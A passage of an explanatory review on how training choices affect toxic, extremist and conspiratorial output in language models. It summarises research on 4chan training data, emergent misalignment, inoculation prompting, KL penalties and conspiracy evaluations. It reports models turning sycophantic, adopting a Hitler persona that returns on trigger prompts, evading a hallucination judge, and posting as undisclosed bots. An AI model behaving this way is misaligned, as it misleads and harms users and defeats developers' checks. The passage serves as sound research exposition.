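| Rewrites and the model's own attempts, chosen by a judge | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting alone accounted for most of the safety improvement. But the first two models wrote so poorly that they almost never beat the original Llama on quality, and incoherent text can pass a safety test. In another run, a model that learned only from its own attempts ended up producing meaningless but safe strings of words and symbols.

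Tan and colleagues found that rewarding safety didn't improve factual accuracy, and that rewarding accuracy didn't improve safety. Rewarding accuracy did raise the average score on factual tests, from 42.3 to 57.6. A developer worried about conspiracy theories would therefore need a judge that checks facts as well as safety.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added fringe text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan in proportions from 0% to 25%. The posts came from a dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) describe in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. It contains 134.5 million posts from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is known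 for racism and conspiracy theories.

After pretraining, Li and colleagues tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares the model trained without 4chan data to the one trained with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better in every column.

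| Training text and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it when neither was steered, but less toxic when both were steered, at any strength.

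The model with the lowest score, 2.6, was much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss was 3.23, which means its perplexity was almost twice as high as at a loss of 2.62. Weak steering is the more useful comparison. On ToxiGen, which includes hostile statements about minority groups, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the C4 model with strong steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better.

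The C4 model was trained only on filtered text, but its continuations of hostile prompts were still fairly toxic, scoring 41.4. Either the filtering left in enough toxic material to cause this, or the prompts themselves supplied it.

### Why the corrected model became less toxic

Researchers often find that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

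$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the directions for "toxic" and "angry" are 60 degrees apart, their overlap is 0.5. Moving the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves it half a unit away from anger, which might spoil a scene in a novel. At 84 degrees, the side effect is about a tenth of a unit.

Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on artificial sequences. Rare sequences were the most entangled, and adding more examples of them made them less so. Li and colleagues expected toxicity to behave the same way in a real language model, where filtering makes toxic text rare.

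They tested this indirectly by training simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity in different parts of Olmo-1B. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the model trained with none. More importantly, the classifiers for a few parts of the 4chan model were especially accurate, and steering targets those parts.

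The 4chan posts therefore made toxic continuations more probable, which raised the unsteered model's toxicity score, but they also made toxicity easier to isolate, which made steering work better. With steering on, the second effect outweighed the first up to 10% 4chan data. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered C4 model.

The benefit extended beyond steering, but its size depended on the method. After supervised fine-tuning, toxicity on ToxiGen was 39.3 without 4chan data and 37.6 with 10% 4chan data, a small difference. After direct preference optimisation, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5.

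Li and colleagues also ran automated jailbreak attacks with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, about 80% succeeded against each model. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance.

### What the 4chan experiment leaves open

The 4chan text did little harm to the model's abilities in these tests. For the same amount of training text, accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% without 4chan and 32.1% when 4chan made up 10% of the text. But guessing gives 25%, so the model had little knowledge to lose. Leading models are far larger and train on far more than the roughly 20 to 26 billion tokens used here. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right proportion for their own models by experiment.

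The scores also come from Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the models endorsed conspiracy theories, although the 4chan board is full of them. Conspiracy theories may be harder to isolate as one direction than toxicity, which has a fairly recognisable style, because they range from obscene rants to mock scholarship.

The correction also has to stay in place, because anyone with the model's parameters can turn steering off and get the more toxic version. Li and colleagues didn't loosen a corrected model's preference for conventional text afterwards, so it is unclear whether rewarding entropy or novelty would make the model produce text like 4chan's again. If it did, the model trained on more of that text would probably be worse.

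Tan and colleagues' results and the 4chan experiment are both evidence against deleting all unpleasant text. In both cases, models became safer when they were exposed to some unsafe text and then learned, or were steered, to respond differently. Another option is to label such text instead of removing it.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on the same collection of 4chan posts. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on the board without disclosing that they were bots. The Gradient (2022) reports that the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days.

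The model reproduced the board's hatred and distrust, as Kilcher intended, but it also brought them into other subjects. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, KCramer described four trials with harmless social media posts as prompts. In one, the model turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Four trials by one user are too few to show how often this happens. Hugging Face eventually removed the model, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

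Kilcher also claimed that fine-tuning on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). He based this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. He emphasised the version in which the model chooses the one correct answer from a list.

GPT-4chan scored 22.5%, less than one question below the 22.6% that *Scaling Language Models (2021)* gives for random guessing. GPT-J and GPT-3 scored slightly lower because they favoured the popular misconceptions. The Gradient suggests that fine-tuning made GPT-4chan forget some of those misconceptions and answer more randomly, and that training GPT-J on random strings would also have raised its score.

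GPT-4chan also did better than those models when it wrote its own answers. But TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if the answer is irrelevant. An insult in reply to a question about vaccines could therefore count as truthful. Kilcher acknowledged that the benchmark had shortcomings.

The result does show that moving a model away from conventional text can weaken conventional errors, but not that the model learned anything true in their place. Curated text looks more promising in this respect. *TruthfulQA (2021)* found that larger models were generally less truthful, while Galactica beat other models on the benchmark and improved with size.

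### When every example passes

GPT-4chan also shows why filtering pretraining text can't be enough, because a later developer can put the fringe text back through fine-tuning. A company that screens customers' fine-tuning data would easily catch a collection of 4chan posts. It would have more trouble with datasets like Graham and colleagues' economics and music answers, which passed moderation.

Moderation usually judges one example at a time, so it may miss a slant that exists only in the selection. In Graham and colleagues' 50 answers promoting food supplements, for example, research supported every claim, and every dose was within the range tested in studies. But the answers stressed whatever favoured the product and ended by urging the reader to buy it. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1's pushback against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59, and the model supported a user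 who had stopped taking antipsychotic medication.

A developer could start checking the whole dataset by counting. Suppose 200 answers about economics each lean slightly left or right, and 130 lean right. No single answer is a problem, but if each were equally likely to lean either way, 130 or more would lean right in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets. The developer could also count answers by tone, recommended product or trust in official sources.

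Counting works only for slants someone thinks to look for, and it needs a sensible reference point. Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers took no side, yet training on them moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started.

Graham and colleagues suggest using few-shot prompting as a low-compute preview of fine-tuning. A developer doesn't need to label the slant first. Repeating the preview with several random sets of examples reduces the influence of any one example.

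Graham and colleagues tried the preview on two datasets from other researchers. The first had been used to train a model to claim that it was conscious, which also changed its other preferences. The preview produced those related preferences at an average rate of 27.4%, close to the 31.5% after fine-tuning. The second dataset was the insecure code that caused emergent misalignment. The preview showed no broad misalignment there, so a developer using it to screen data would miss the problem. Graham and colleagues consider this result expected, since a prompt can't override safety training.

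A worrying preview is therefore a good reason to inspect a dataset, but a dataset can still be unsafe when its preview looks clean. The developer can fine-tune a trial copy of the model they plan to release and test it on subjects outside the dataset. The trial should use the same model because the right-leaning economics answers shifted Gemma 3 only about a fifth as far as GPT-4.1.

### What filters remove by mistake

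Filters make more mistakes with some groups' writing than with others'. Toxicity classifiers have often flagged harmless posts in African American English, and they can flag words that a minority group uses about itself as slurs. If a filter removes such posts from the training text, the model learns less about how these groups write.

Rewriting can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues report that their method removed non-standard spellings along with rare toxic words, and that it can weaken sarcasm and emotional force. They didn't measure whose writing changed most. They acknowledge that toxicity classifiers can be biased and misjudge context.

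Filtering could also remove lawful dissent, because Tan and colleagues' safety judge classifies text as "safe or not" without a definition of "safe". A judge like that might reject a pamphlet calling for a general strike or an accurate news report of police violence. A filter for conspiracy theories could also remove the histories that explain why the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forgery, since they quote it at length. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

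Filtering by accepted opinion would also remove some of the ideas that exploration is meant to find. A filter based on the medical consensus of the early 1980s might have dropped Marshall and Warren's reports linking a bacterium to ulcers. A model trained without those reports would be much less likely to suggest a bacterial cause, so a reward for unusual but correct answers would have little to reinforce.

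## Which training methods keep exploration within bounds?

A developer who keeps the ulcer reports in the training text will probably keep some conspiracy theories too. The developer must then make the model more adventurous where that is useful, such as when writing fiction or suggesting hypotheses, without changing its answers to other questions.

Developers can keep the model's ordinary answers stable while it learns something new, reward unusual text only when it passes a check, or teach the model to associate unusual output with a particular context. Researchers designed most of these methods to contain emergent misalignment or false claims, so the evidence about exploration is again indirect.

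### Seven ways to contain a side effect

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares, in two settings, seven ways to teach a model a skill while preventing unwanted changes to its other behaviour.

In the medical setting, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved normally otherwise. This was a stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one context and harmful outside it. For example, a novelist might want a model to write convincing speeches for a cult leader, but not to use the same arguments when someone asks about vaccines.

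In the arithmetic setting, a small Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer. The answer was always right, so the example response always agreed. Training improved the model's arithmetic but also made it sycophantic. It more often confirmed false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, even on questions it could answer correctly.

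All seven methods used alignment data, or examples of desired behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues kept this data to less than a quarter of the size of the training data because developers can't write examples for every subject. The alignment data for the medical setting consisted of about 300 helpful, harmless and honest answers. The data for the arithmetic setting consisted only of answers that corrected users who named the wrong capital city.

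| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on the task and the alignment data together, sometimes with extra weight on the alignment data | Didn't prevent misalignment unless the extra weight was large enough to harm the skill |
| KL penalty | Charges the model for departing from the reference model on the alignment data | Among the best in both settings |
| Representation constraint | Keeps the model's internal activity on the alignment data close to the reference model's | Promising in arithmetic |
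| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each training update that lies along the alignment data's own update | Best balance in arithmetic |
| Direct preference optimisation | Teaches the model to prefer good answers to bad ones while it learns the task | Among the best in medicine |
| Safe LoRA | Adjusts the parameter changes to fit the difference between the base model and its aligned version | Worse than the other methods |
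| O-LoRA | Keeps the parameter changes for the task at right angles to those for the alignment data | Poor |

In the medical setting, Azarbal and colleagues found that the methods that best protected the model's general behaviour consistently left it with less of the skill. Longer training with the KL penalty reduced this tradeoff but didn't remove it.

The ranking in the arithmetic setting is uncertain because results varied widely across six training runs. The advantage of the KL penalty over mixing is more certain, since other researchers found it independently on the same medical data.

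### Why the penalty worked better than mixing

Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the usual training loss on the task and $A$ the alignment data. Mixing with a weight λ minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in A}\left[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

while the penalty minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right]$$

Suppose someone asks whether to lend money to a friend. The reference model would begin its answer with "It" 70% of the time, "Only" 25% and "Yes" 5%. The answer in the alignment data begins with "Only". With mixing, the loss on the first word starts at −ln 0.25, or 1.39, and falls to zero if the model learns to always begin with "Only". The KL penalty starts at zero and would rise to 1.39 after the same change.

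Mixing alignment data into training teaches the model the particular answers in that data. The model can memorise 300 answers and still change its behaviour on other prompts, a kind of overfitting that Azarbal and colleagues observed. The penalty compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those of the original model, so the model has to preserve much more of its original behaviour to keep the penalty low.

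One reader was surprised by the size of the gap and pointed out that the two methods should be similar if the reference model had written the alignment answers. The mathematics supports this. Averaged over answers that the reference model writes, the mixing loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[-\log\pi(y)\right]=H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\right)$$

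The reference model's entropy doesn't change during training, so only a KL divergence remains, though in the opposite direction to the usual penalty.

The answers in the medical setting were the preferred ones from ranked pairs, and some were good only compared with the rejected answer. This may be why mixing them in slightly worsened the model's general behaviour. A more diverse safety dataset did better.

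In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary answers that GPT-4.1 itself had written. Even when only a tenth of the data was ordinary, the model gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of the standard questions. This fits the reader's explanation, although the task and the model also differed from those in the medical setting.

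But mixing had partly hidden the problem. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure-code examples, the same model gave misaligned answers 43% of the time. Azarbal and colleagues tested their medical models on ordinary questions, so a KL penalty on alignment data could have the same weakness, undetected.

### Where to apply the penalty

Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty only to the alignment data, which left the model free to change on medical questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied it to the fine-tuning data instead. This prevented emergent misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, and the model did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task.

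Where a developer applies the penalty matters a great deal for exploration. If the developer wants stranger poems, a penalty on poetry prompts works against that goal by penalizing every strange poem. Applying the penalty only to questions about medicine and history lets the developer loosen the preference for conventional text in poetry while keeping it for those questions.

The protection may be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that broad misalignment returns if training continues briefly without the penalty.

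They got their best overall results by choosing the alignment data more carefully. Let $L_{\text{mis}}$ be an answer's average surprise per token to several deliberately misaligned models, and $L_{\text{al}}$ its surprise to the aligned model. They scored each answer by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that stops answers with very low surprise from dominating. An answer with a surprise of 2 to the misaligned models and 1 to the aligned model scores about 1. An answer with surprises of 1.1 and 1 scores about 0.1, because both kinds of model would readily write it and it teaches little about the difference.

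Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals. Training on those made the model less coherent on general questions, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. A developer worried about fringe text could score answers with models fine-tuned on conspiracy theories, but the researchers tested only harmful code and bad legal, medical and security advice.

The subject of the alignment data also matters. In the arithmetic setting, only alignment examples about greatest common divisors protected the model's answers on that topic. Azarbal and colleagues explored this further by teaching a small model to colour points according to their position and an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, such as "joyful", and the model got every other category of word wrong as well.

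Adding one word from another category usually corrected the colours for that word and little else. With five words, the improvement spread further. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect, probably because they most resemble the words whose colours had changed. If language models generally behave this way, a model that learns to write satirical conspiracy theories will most need alignment data about real ones.

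### Rewarding good writing only when it is accurate

Developers can also build a limit into the reward. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, wanted a model to write more creatively without hallucinating, which here means making claims that a given source document doesn't support. A judge model reads the source and the answer and marks any unsupported passages. If $W$ is a score for the quality of the writing, the reward is

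$$R=\begin{cases}1+W & \text{if the judge marks nothing}\\[4pt]-\dfrac{\text{length of marked text}}{\text{length of answer}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The usual alternative is a weighted sum, which averages the scores for accuracy and writing. Suppose the writing score runs from 0 to 1 and a model produces three summaries of a news report:

| Summary | Weighted sum | HARPO |
|---|---|---|
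| Vivid, 10% unsupported | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| Dull, fully supported | 0.5 | 1 |
| Vivid, fully supported | 1 | 2 |

HARPO trains with GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. With the weighted sum, the average is 0.65, so training discourages the dull but accurate summary almost as much as the vivid but inaccurate one. With HARPO, the average is 0.97, so training slightly encourages the dull but accurate summary and discourages only the inaccurate one.

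Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. The summaries covered 831 documents, and the questions required information from several documents.

| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
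| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Weighted sum | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Rewarding only the writing more than tripled the rate of hallucination in summaries, a clear case of a looser style reducing reliability. HARPO produced 9 flawed summaries, compared with 31 for the weighted sum, and scored about one point lower on creative writing. The two methods were nearly equal on question answering.

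The condition may not be the main reason for HARPO's results. HARPO also changes the mix of tasks during training, from 95% creative tasks at the start to 5% at the end, much as Dai and colleagues' curiosity bonus faded during training. When Yu and colleagues kept the mix constant, 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations, which is no better than with the weighted sum. When they reversed the order, the rate was 9.64% and the creative score rose to 34.30. They ran each experiment only once.

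The judge also makes mistakes. On test summaries with human labels, it detected 61% of those that contained hallucinations, and 81% of its flags were correct. The same judge provided both the training reward and the final hallucination rates, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to make unsupported claims that the judge misses.

### A condition for extremist text

An equivalent reward would give credit for originality only if a judge found no extremist text. HARPO's judge compares the answer with a source document. A judge of extremism has no such document, so it needs a definition of extremism that works for very different kinds of writing, such as a recruiting pamphlet and a novel about a recruiter, which may contain the same speech.

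The judge would also need human-labelled examples, including quotations, satire, history and fiction. Marking the offending passages as well as the whole text should help, as it did for HARPO's judge, but Yu and colleagues note that this takes much more work. The labellers should include people from the groups under attack, because they are more likely to recognise coded insults.

If this judge missed as large a share of cases as HARPO's did, training would favour the kinds it misses, such as euphemisms or new code words, which are also more original than familiar slurs. A judge not used in training would give a fairer measure of the result.

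False alarms do a different kind of harm by reducing exploration. If the judge flags a work of history or a story with a racist character, the model loses its reward for a legitimate answer. After enough of these mistakes, it will avoid those subjects altogether.

A judge that screens for extremism would also pass conspiracy theories that attack no group. Blocking those requires a judge that checks facts, which could also reject the once-fringe claim that a bacterium causes ulcers. HARPO avoids this problem by checking answers only against the document the model was given, so it would pass a faithful summary of a flat-earth essay.

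### Labels and creativity markers

Developers can also try to confine unusual output to a context they control. Korbak and colleagues tested an early version of this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored segments of the pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" label before each one. The model still learned from the bad text, but developers could ask for good text by starting the prompt with the "good" label.

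In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) use markers to control variety rather than quality. They generated 12,000 answers to 4,000 writing prompts with BACo, the method in which a base model and its aligned version take turns choosing tokens. They put start and end markers around each stretch of text from the base model, then fine-tuned the aligned model on these answers. The fine-tuned model inserts the markers itself and writes without a second model.

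For Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference in meaning between stories for the same prompt rose by 48%, and the share of names unique among those stories rose from 18% to 37%. Human judges found the new model's stories more creative in 70% of comparisons and more diverse in 57%, but the diversity result could be due to chance because the test used only 50 prompts.

An automatic judge scored the stories slightly lower for coherence (3.55 out of 5, down from 3.69) and clearly lower for relevance to the prompt (3.39, down from 3.99), but a separate model of writing quality rated them higher. The markers seem to help, because fine-tuning on the same kind of answers without markers usually gave lower quality. For Qwen2.5-7B, coherence was 3.82 with markers and 2.98 without.

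The wider search also made later training more effective. Sahu and colleagues used GRPO to train an ordinary version of Qwen3-8B and a CreativeInstruct version on mathematics. On AMC, a set of competition problems outside the training data, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 43.8% for the ordinary model and from 42.8% to 47.8% for the CreativeInstruct model.

The markers show where the model is imitating a base model, which has had no safety training, but they don't restrict what it writes there. Sahu and colleagues' main tests cover creativity, quality and mathematics, which wouldn't reveal an increase in conspiracy theories. A developer could block the start marker when a user asks about medicine or politics, which isn't possible with a model that is more exploratory everywhere. It is unknown whether this would restore the original answers, since fine-tuning may also have changed the text outside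 the markers.

### Inoculation prompting

An inoculation prompt describes an unwanted trait during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

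Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model. The model already writes Spanish when told to, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general. The prompt doesn't ask for capitals, so the model has to learn to use them.

The same reasoning applies to the provocateur example, in which each answer was 1.2 times as likely to come from a provocateur as from an assistant. If the prompt has already told the assistant to be provocative, a provocative answer is weak evidence about its character. The factor of 1.2 then falls toward 1, and the provocateur's share hardly grows, however many answers the model is trained on.

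The researchers tried this on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of unpopular aesthetic tastes like those in Woodruff's earlier experiment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three. The models kept the narrow behaviour they had learned, and continued to express unpopular tastes without the prompt, which is close to what a developer of an adventurous model wants.

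The prompt has to describe the right trait. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical one without them didn't. A second, independent paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) reports that prompts tend to suppress a trait better after training if they bring it out more strongly beforehand.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused. A model that reliably refuses to write extremist propaganda may therefore be harder to inoculate against it.

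### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait if a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and then tested it with other system prompts. Some harmless prompts, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking, led to misaligned answers.

The rate of such answers was especially high with an instruction that closely follows the lines xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. The original GPT-4.1 gave none under that instruction, so inoculation had made the model vulnerable to an ordinary-looking change of prompt.

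They found a similar weakness in Betley and colleagues' security-class data, which had seemed harmless in the main tests. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question included similar classroom wording.

In the closest test on extremist material, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. When the researchers then asked the model for its name in that format, the answer was Hitler 31% of the time without inoculation.

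They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers without that instruction, but nearly all answers contained that claim when it was present. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered the persona in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered it.

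This matters for developers of creative models, because users will often ask these models to play a role. A different training prompt worked much better. It asked for answers that a well-known person from the twentieth century might give, and the persona returned only when a prompt used very similar wording.

Claiming to be Hitler is not the same as producing propaganda. Inoculation reduced misaligned answers to general questions in the unusual format from 11% to 6%, but the rate rose to 13% when the training instruction was present.

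### Narrower triggers

To make these unwanted triggers narrower, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that either it or another model had written under the inoculation prompt. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned only under the exact training prompt, at a rate of 11.6%, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's answers. This is mildly encouraging for exploration, because reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but the same approach didn't help Qwen3-32B.

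*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the description with a newly learned token that means roughly "quarantine" and that ordinary users would never type. Prompts containing the token raised misalignment, as expected, but so did many prompts that denied being in quarantine or used an English synonym.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a variant of inoculation that leaves some examples without the prompt. Under prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the trait's estimated frequency was lower than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. The traits included writing in capitals and giving dangerous medical advice, so the result may not carry over to conspiracy theories.

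### Steering toward the unwanted trait

Persona steering works on the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Kaczér and colleagues asked a model the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one. Subtracting the average activity for the helpful answers from that for the evil answers gives a direction, $e$, called a persona vector. During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of it to the model's activity $h$:

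$$\tilde h=h+\alpha e$$

This method steers the model toward the bad trait, and only during training, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues steered their 4chan model away from toxicity while it was generating text. Because the added vector already produces the trait, training should build less of it into the parameters. When the developer removes the vector, the model should behave normally.

Steering the model toward evil during training was excellent at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, and the models stayed coherent. But it made some narrow behaviour harder to learn, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning its task, probably because the model then writes its own training answers while steered toward evil, and few of those answers are rewarded. Inoculation prompting also made narrow behaviour harder to learn in these tests, and it protected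 a 7-billion-parameter model less well than a 32-billion-parameter one.

For fringe text, a developer could compute a vector for conspiratorial thinking in the same way. But this vector may overlap with one for scepticism of official accounts, and a model needs that scepticism to question the textbook on ulcers.

Developers may also be able to influence how a model interprets unusual examples before it sees them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, the developer's description of how it should behave, before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning can then adopt different values, depending on the description in those documents. Developers might use similar documents to teach a model that an odd style belongs in fiction and implies nothing about facts or politics, but this use is speculative.

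### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Cost to exploration | Test on fringe or extremist text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in good examples | Suitable answers, preferably from the reference model | Small at first, larger with heavy weighting | Partial: lowered the right-leaning economics model's extremity score in Graham and colleagues' experiment |
| KL penalty on alignment data | Alignment data and the reference model | Some loss of the new skill | None in Azarbal and colleagues' comparison |
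| Conditional reward | An accurate judge | Slightly less creative than a weighted sum | None; Yu and colleagues tested unsupported claims |
| Creativity markers | A base model and an aligned model to write the examples | None measured; variety increased | None in Sahu and colleagues' main tests |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | Can weaken narrow learning | Hitler persona suppressed, but it returned with related prompts |
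| Persona steering | Access to the model's internal activity | Can prevent learning in reinforcement learning | None in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison |

Inoculation, steering and conditional rewards all require a developer to know which side effect to expect. Few people would have guessed that training on dry answers about taxation could lead a model to make antisemitic claims. A KL penalty on varied ordinary questions requires less foresight because it discourages any change in the model's answers to them, whether toward extremism, flattery or mentions of goblins. How much it covers depends on which questions the developer includes.

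The conditional reward, by contrast, applies to creative answers, where the developer has relaxed the penalty and a harmful answer is most likely to earn a reward for being unusual. A developer could therefore use both methods in the same training run, with the penalty on ordinary questions and the condition on creative ones, but none of these studies tried that combination.

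## How can developers detect fringe output before release?

A developer who combined a KL penalty with a conditional reward would still need to check the finished model for fringe text. This is hard because fringe answers may be rare, and text that is a fault in one conversation can be a good answer in another.

### Three behaviours to test

A model might volunteer a fringe claim, agree with a user who makes one, or describe one on request. To test a model on the claim that vaccines contain tracking chips, a tester could first ask how vaccines work and see whether the answer mentions chips. The tester could then pose as a parent who has read about the chips and wants to skip a child's injection. Finally, the tester could ask for a monologue by a character who believes the claim.

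Fringe claims that a model volunteers are the most worrying, because a user who asks an ordinary question has no reason to expect one. Agreeing with a user's fringe claim mostly harms people who already suspect it is true, and developers can easily overlook this behavior. OpenAI, for example, released its flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy. Writing about a fringe claim on request is often legitimate, because novelists, teachers and historians need such text.

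A single average can hide how often a model volunteers fringe claims, agrees with them or writes them up on request. Suppose one version does these things in 0%, 10% and 50% of tests, and another does them in 10%, 20% and 30%. Both average 20%, but only the second would raise fringe claims unprompted, for example by bringing up tracking chips with a parent who had asked how vaccines work.

### Rewriting conspiracy theories on request

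Bates and colleagues tested what models do with user-supplied conspiratorial text. Their dataset, ConspirED, contains 1,974 excerpts from online conspiracy articles, each labelled with the features of conspiratorial reasoning it shows. They asked six models to make 50 excerpts sound more journalistic, and to do the same with 50 claims on similar subjects that fact-checkers had found false.

On average, the models complied without objection for 40.3% of the conspiracy excerpts and 19.7% of the false claims. GPT-4o complied for 54% of the excerpts and 30% of the claims, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 28% and 8%. The polished versions often kept the conspiratorial reasoning of the originals.

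Bates and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The excerpts were 80 to 120 words long and the false claims were single sentences, so length may explain part of the gap. The researchers doubt that it explains all of it, because the gap varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 2% of the excerpts and 48% of the claims outright, while Claude rejected 44% and 48%. But the effect of length could also vary by model.

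The models were fairly good at recognising conspiratorial reasoning. GPT-4o scored 59 out of 100 and Claude 57 for naming an excerpt's main feature, compared with 70 for human annotators. But GPT-4o rejected only 6% of the excerpts it had to rewrite, so a developer can't assume that a model that detects conspiratorial reasoning will reject it.

Bates and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the whole dataset, and it rejected 10.3% of the excerpts. It was more likely to reject excerpts that accused someone of evil motives or dismissed counter-evidence. The other features, such as weaving coincidences into a pattern, made no significant difference. A test of lurid examples would therefore overestimate how often the model rejects fringe text.

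Rewriting a text doesn't mean endorsing it, and an editor might have a good reason to request a rewrite. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether the six models would produce a conspiracy theory unprompted.

### What a questionnaire can show

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure people's general tendency to believe in conspiracies, and researchers can give the same questionnaires to a model. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, combined four of these questionnaires into a set of 126 statements. They asked four openly released models, one of which had no safeguards, to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

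The models' average scores were 2.2 for statements about UFOs and aliens, 3.4 for statements that there are no coincidences, and 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public. Their answers rejected a specific fringe belief but leaned toward general suspicion. Corso and colleagues speculate that developers train models against explicit beliefs and find a general outlook harder to target.

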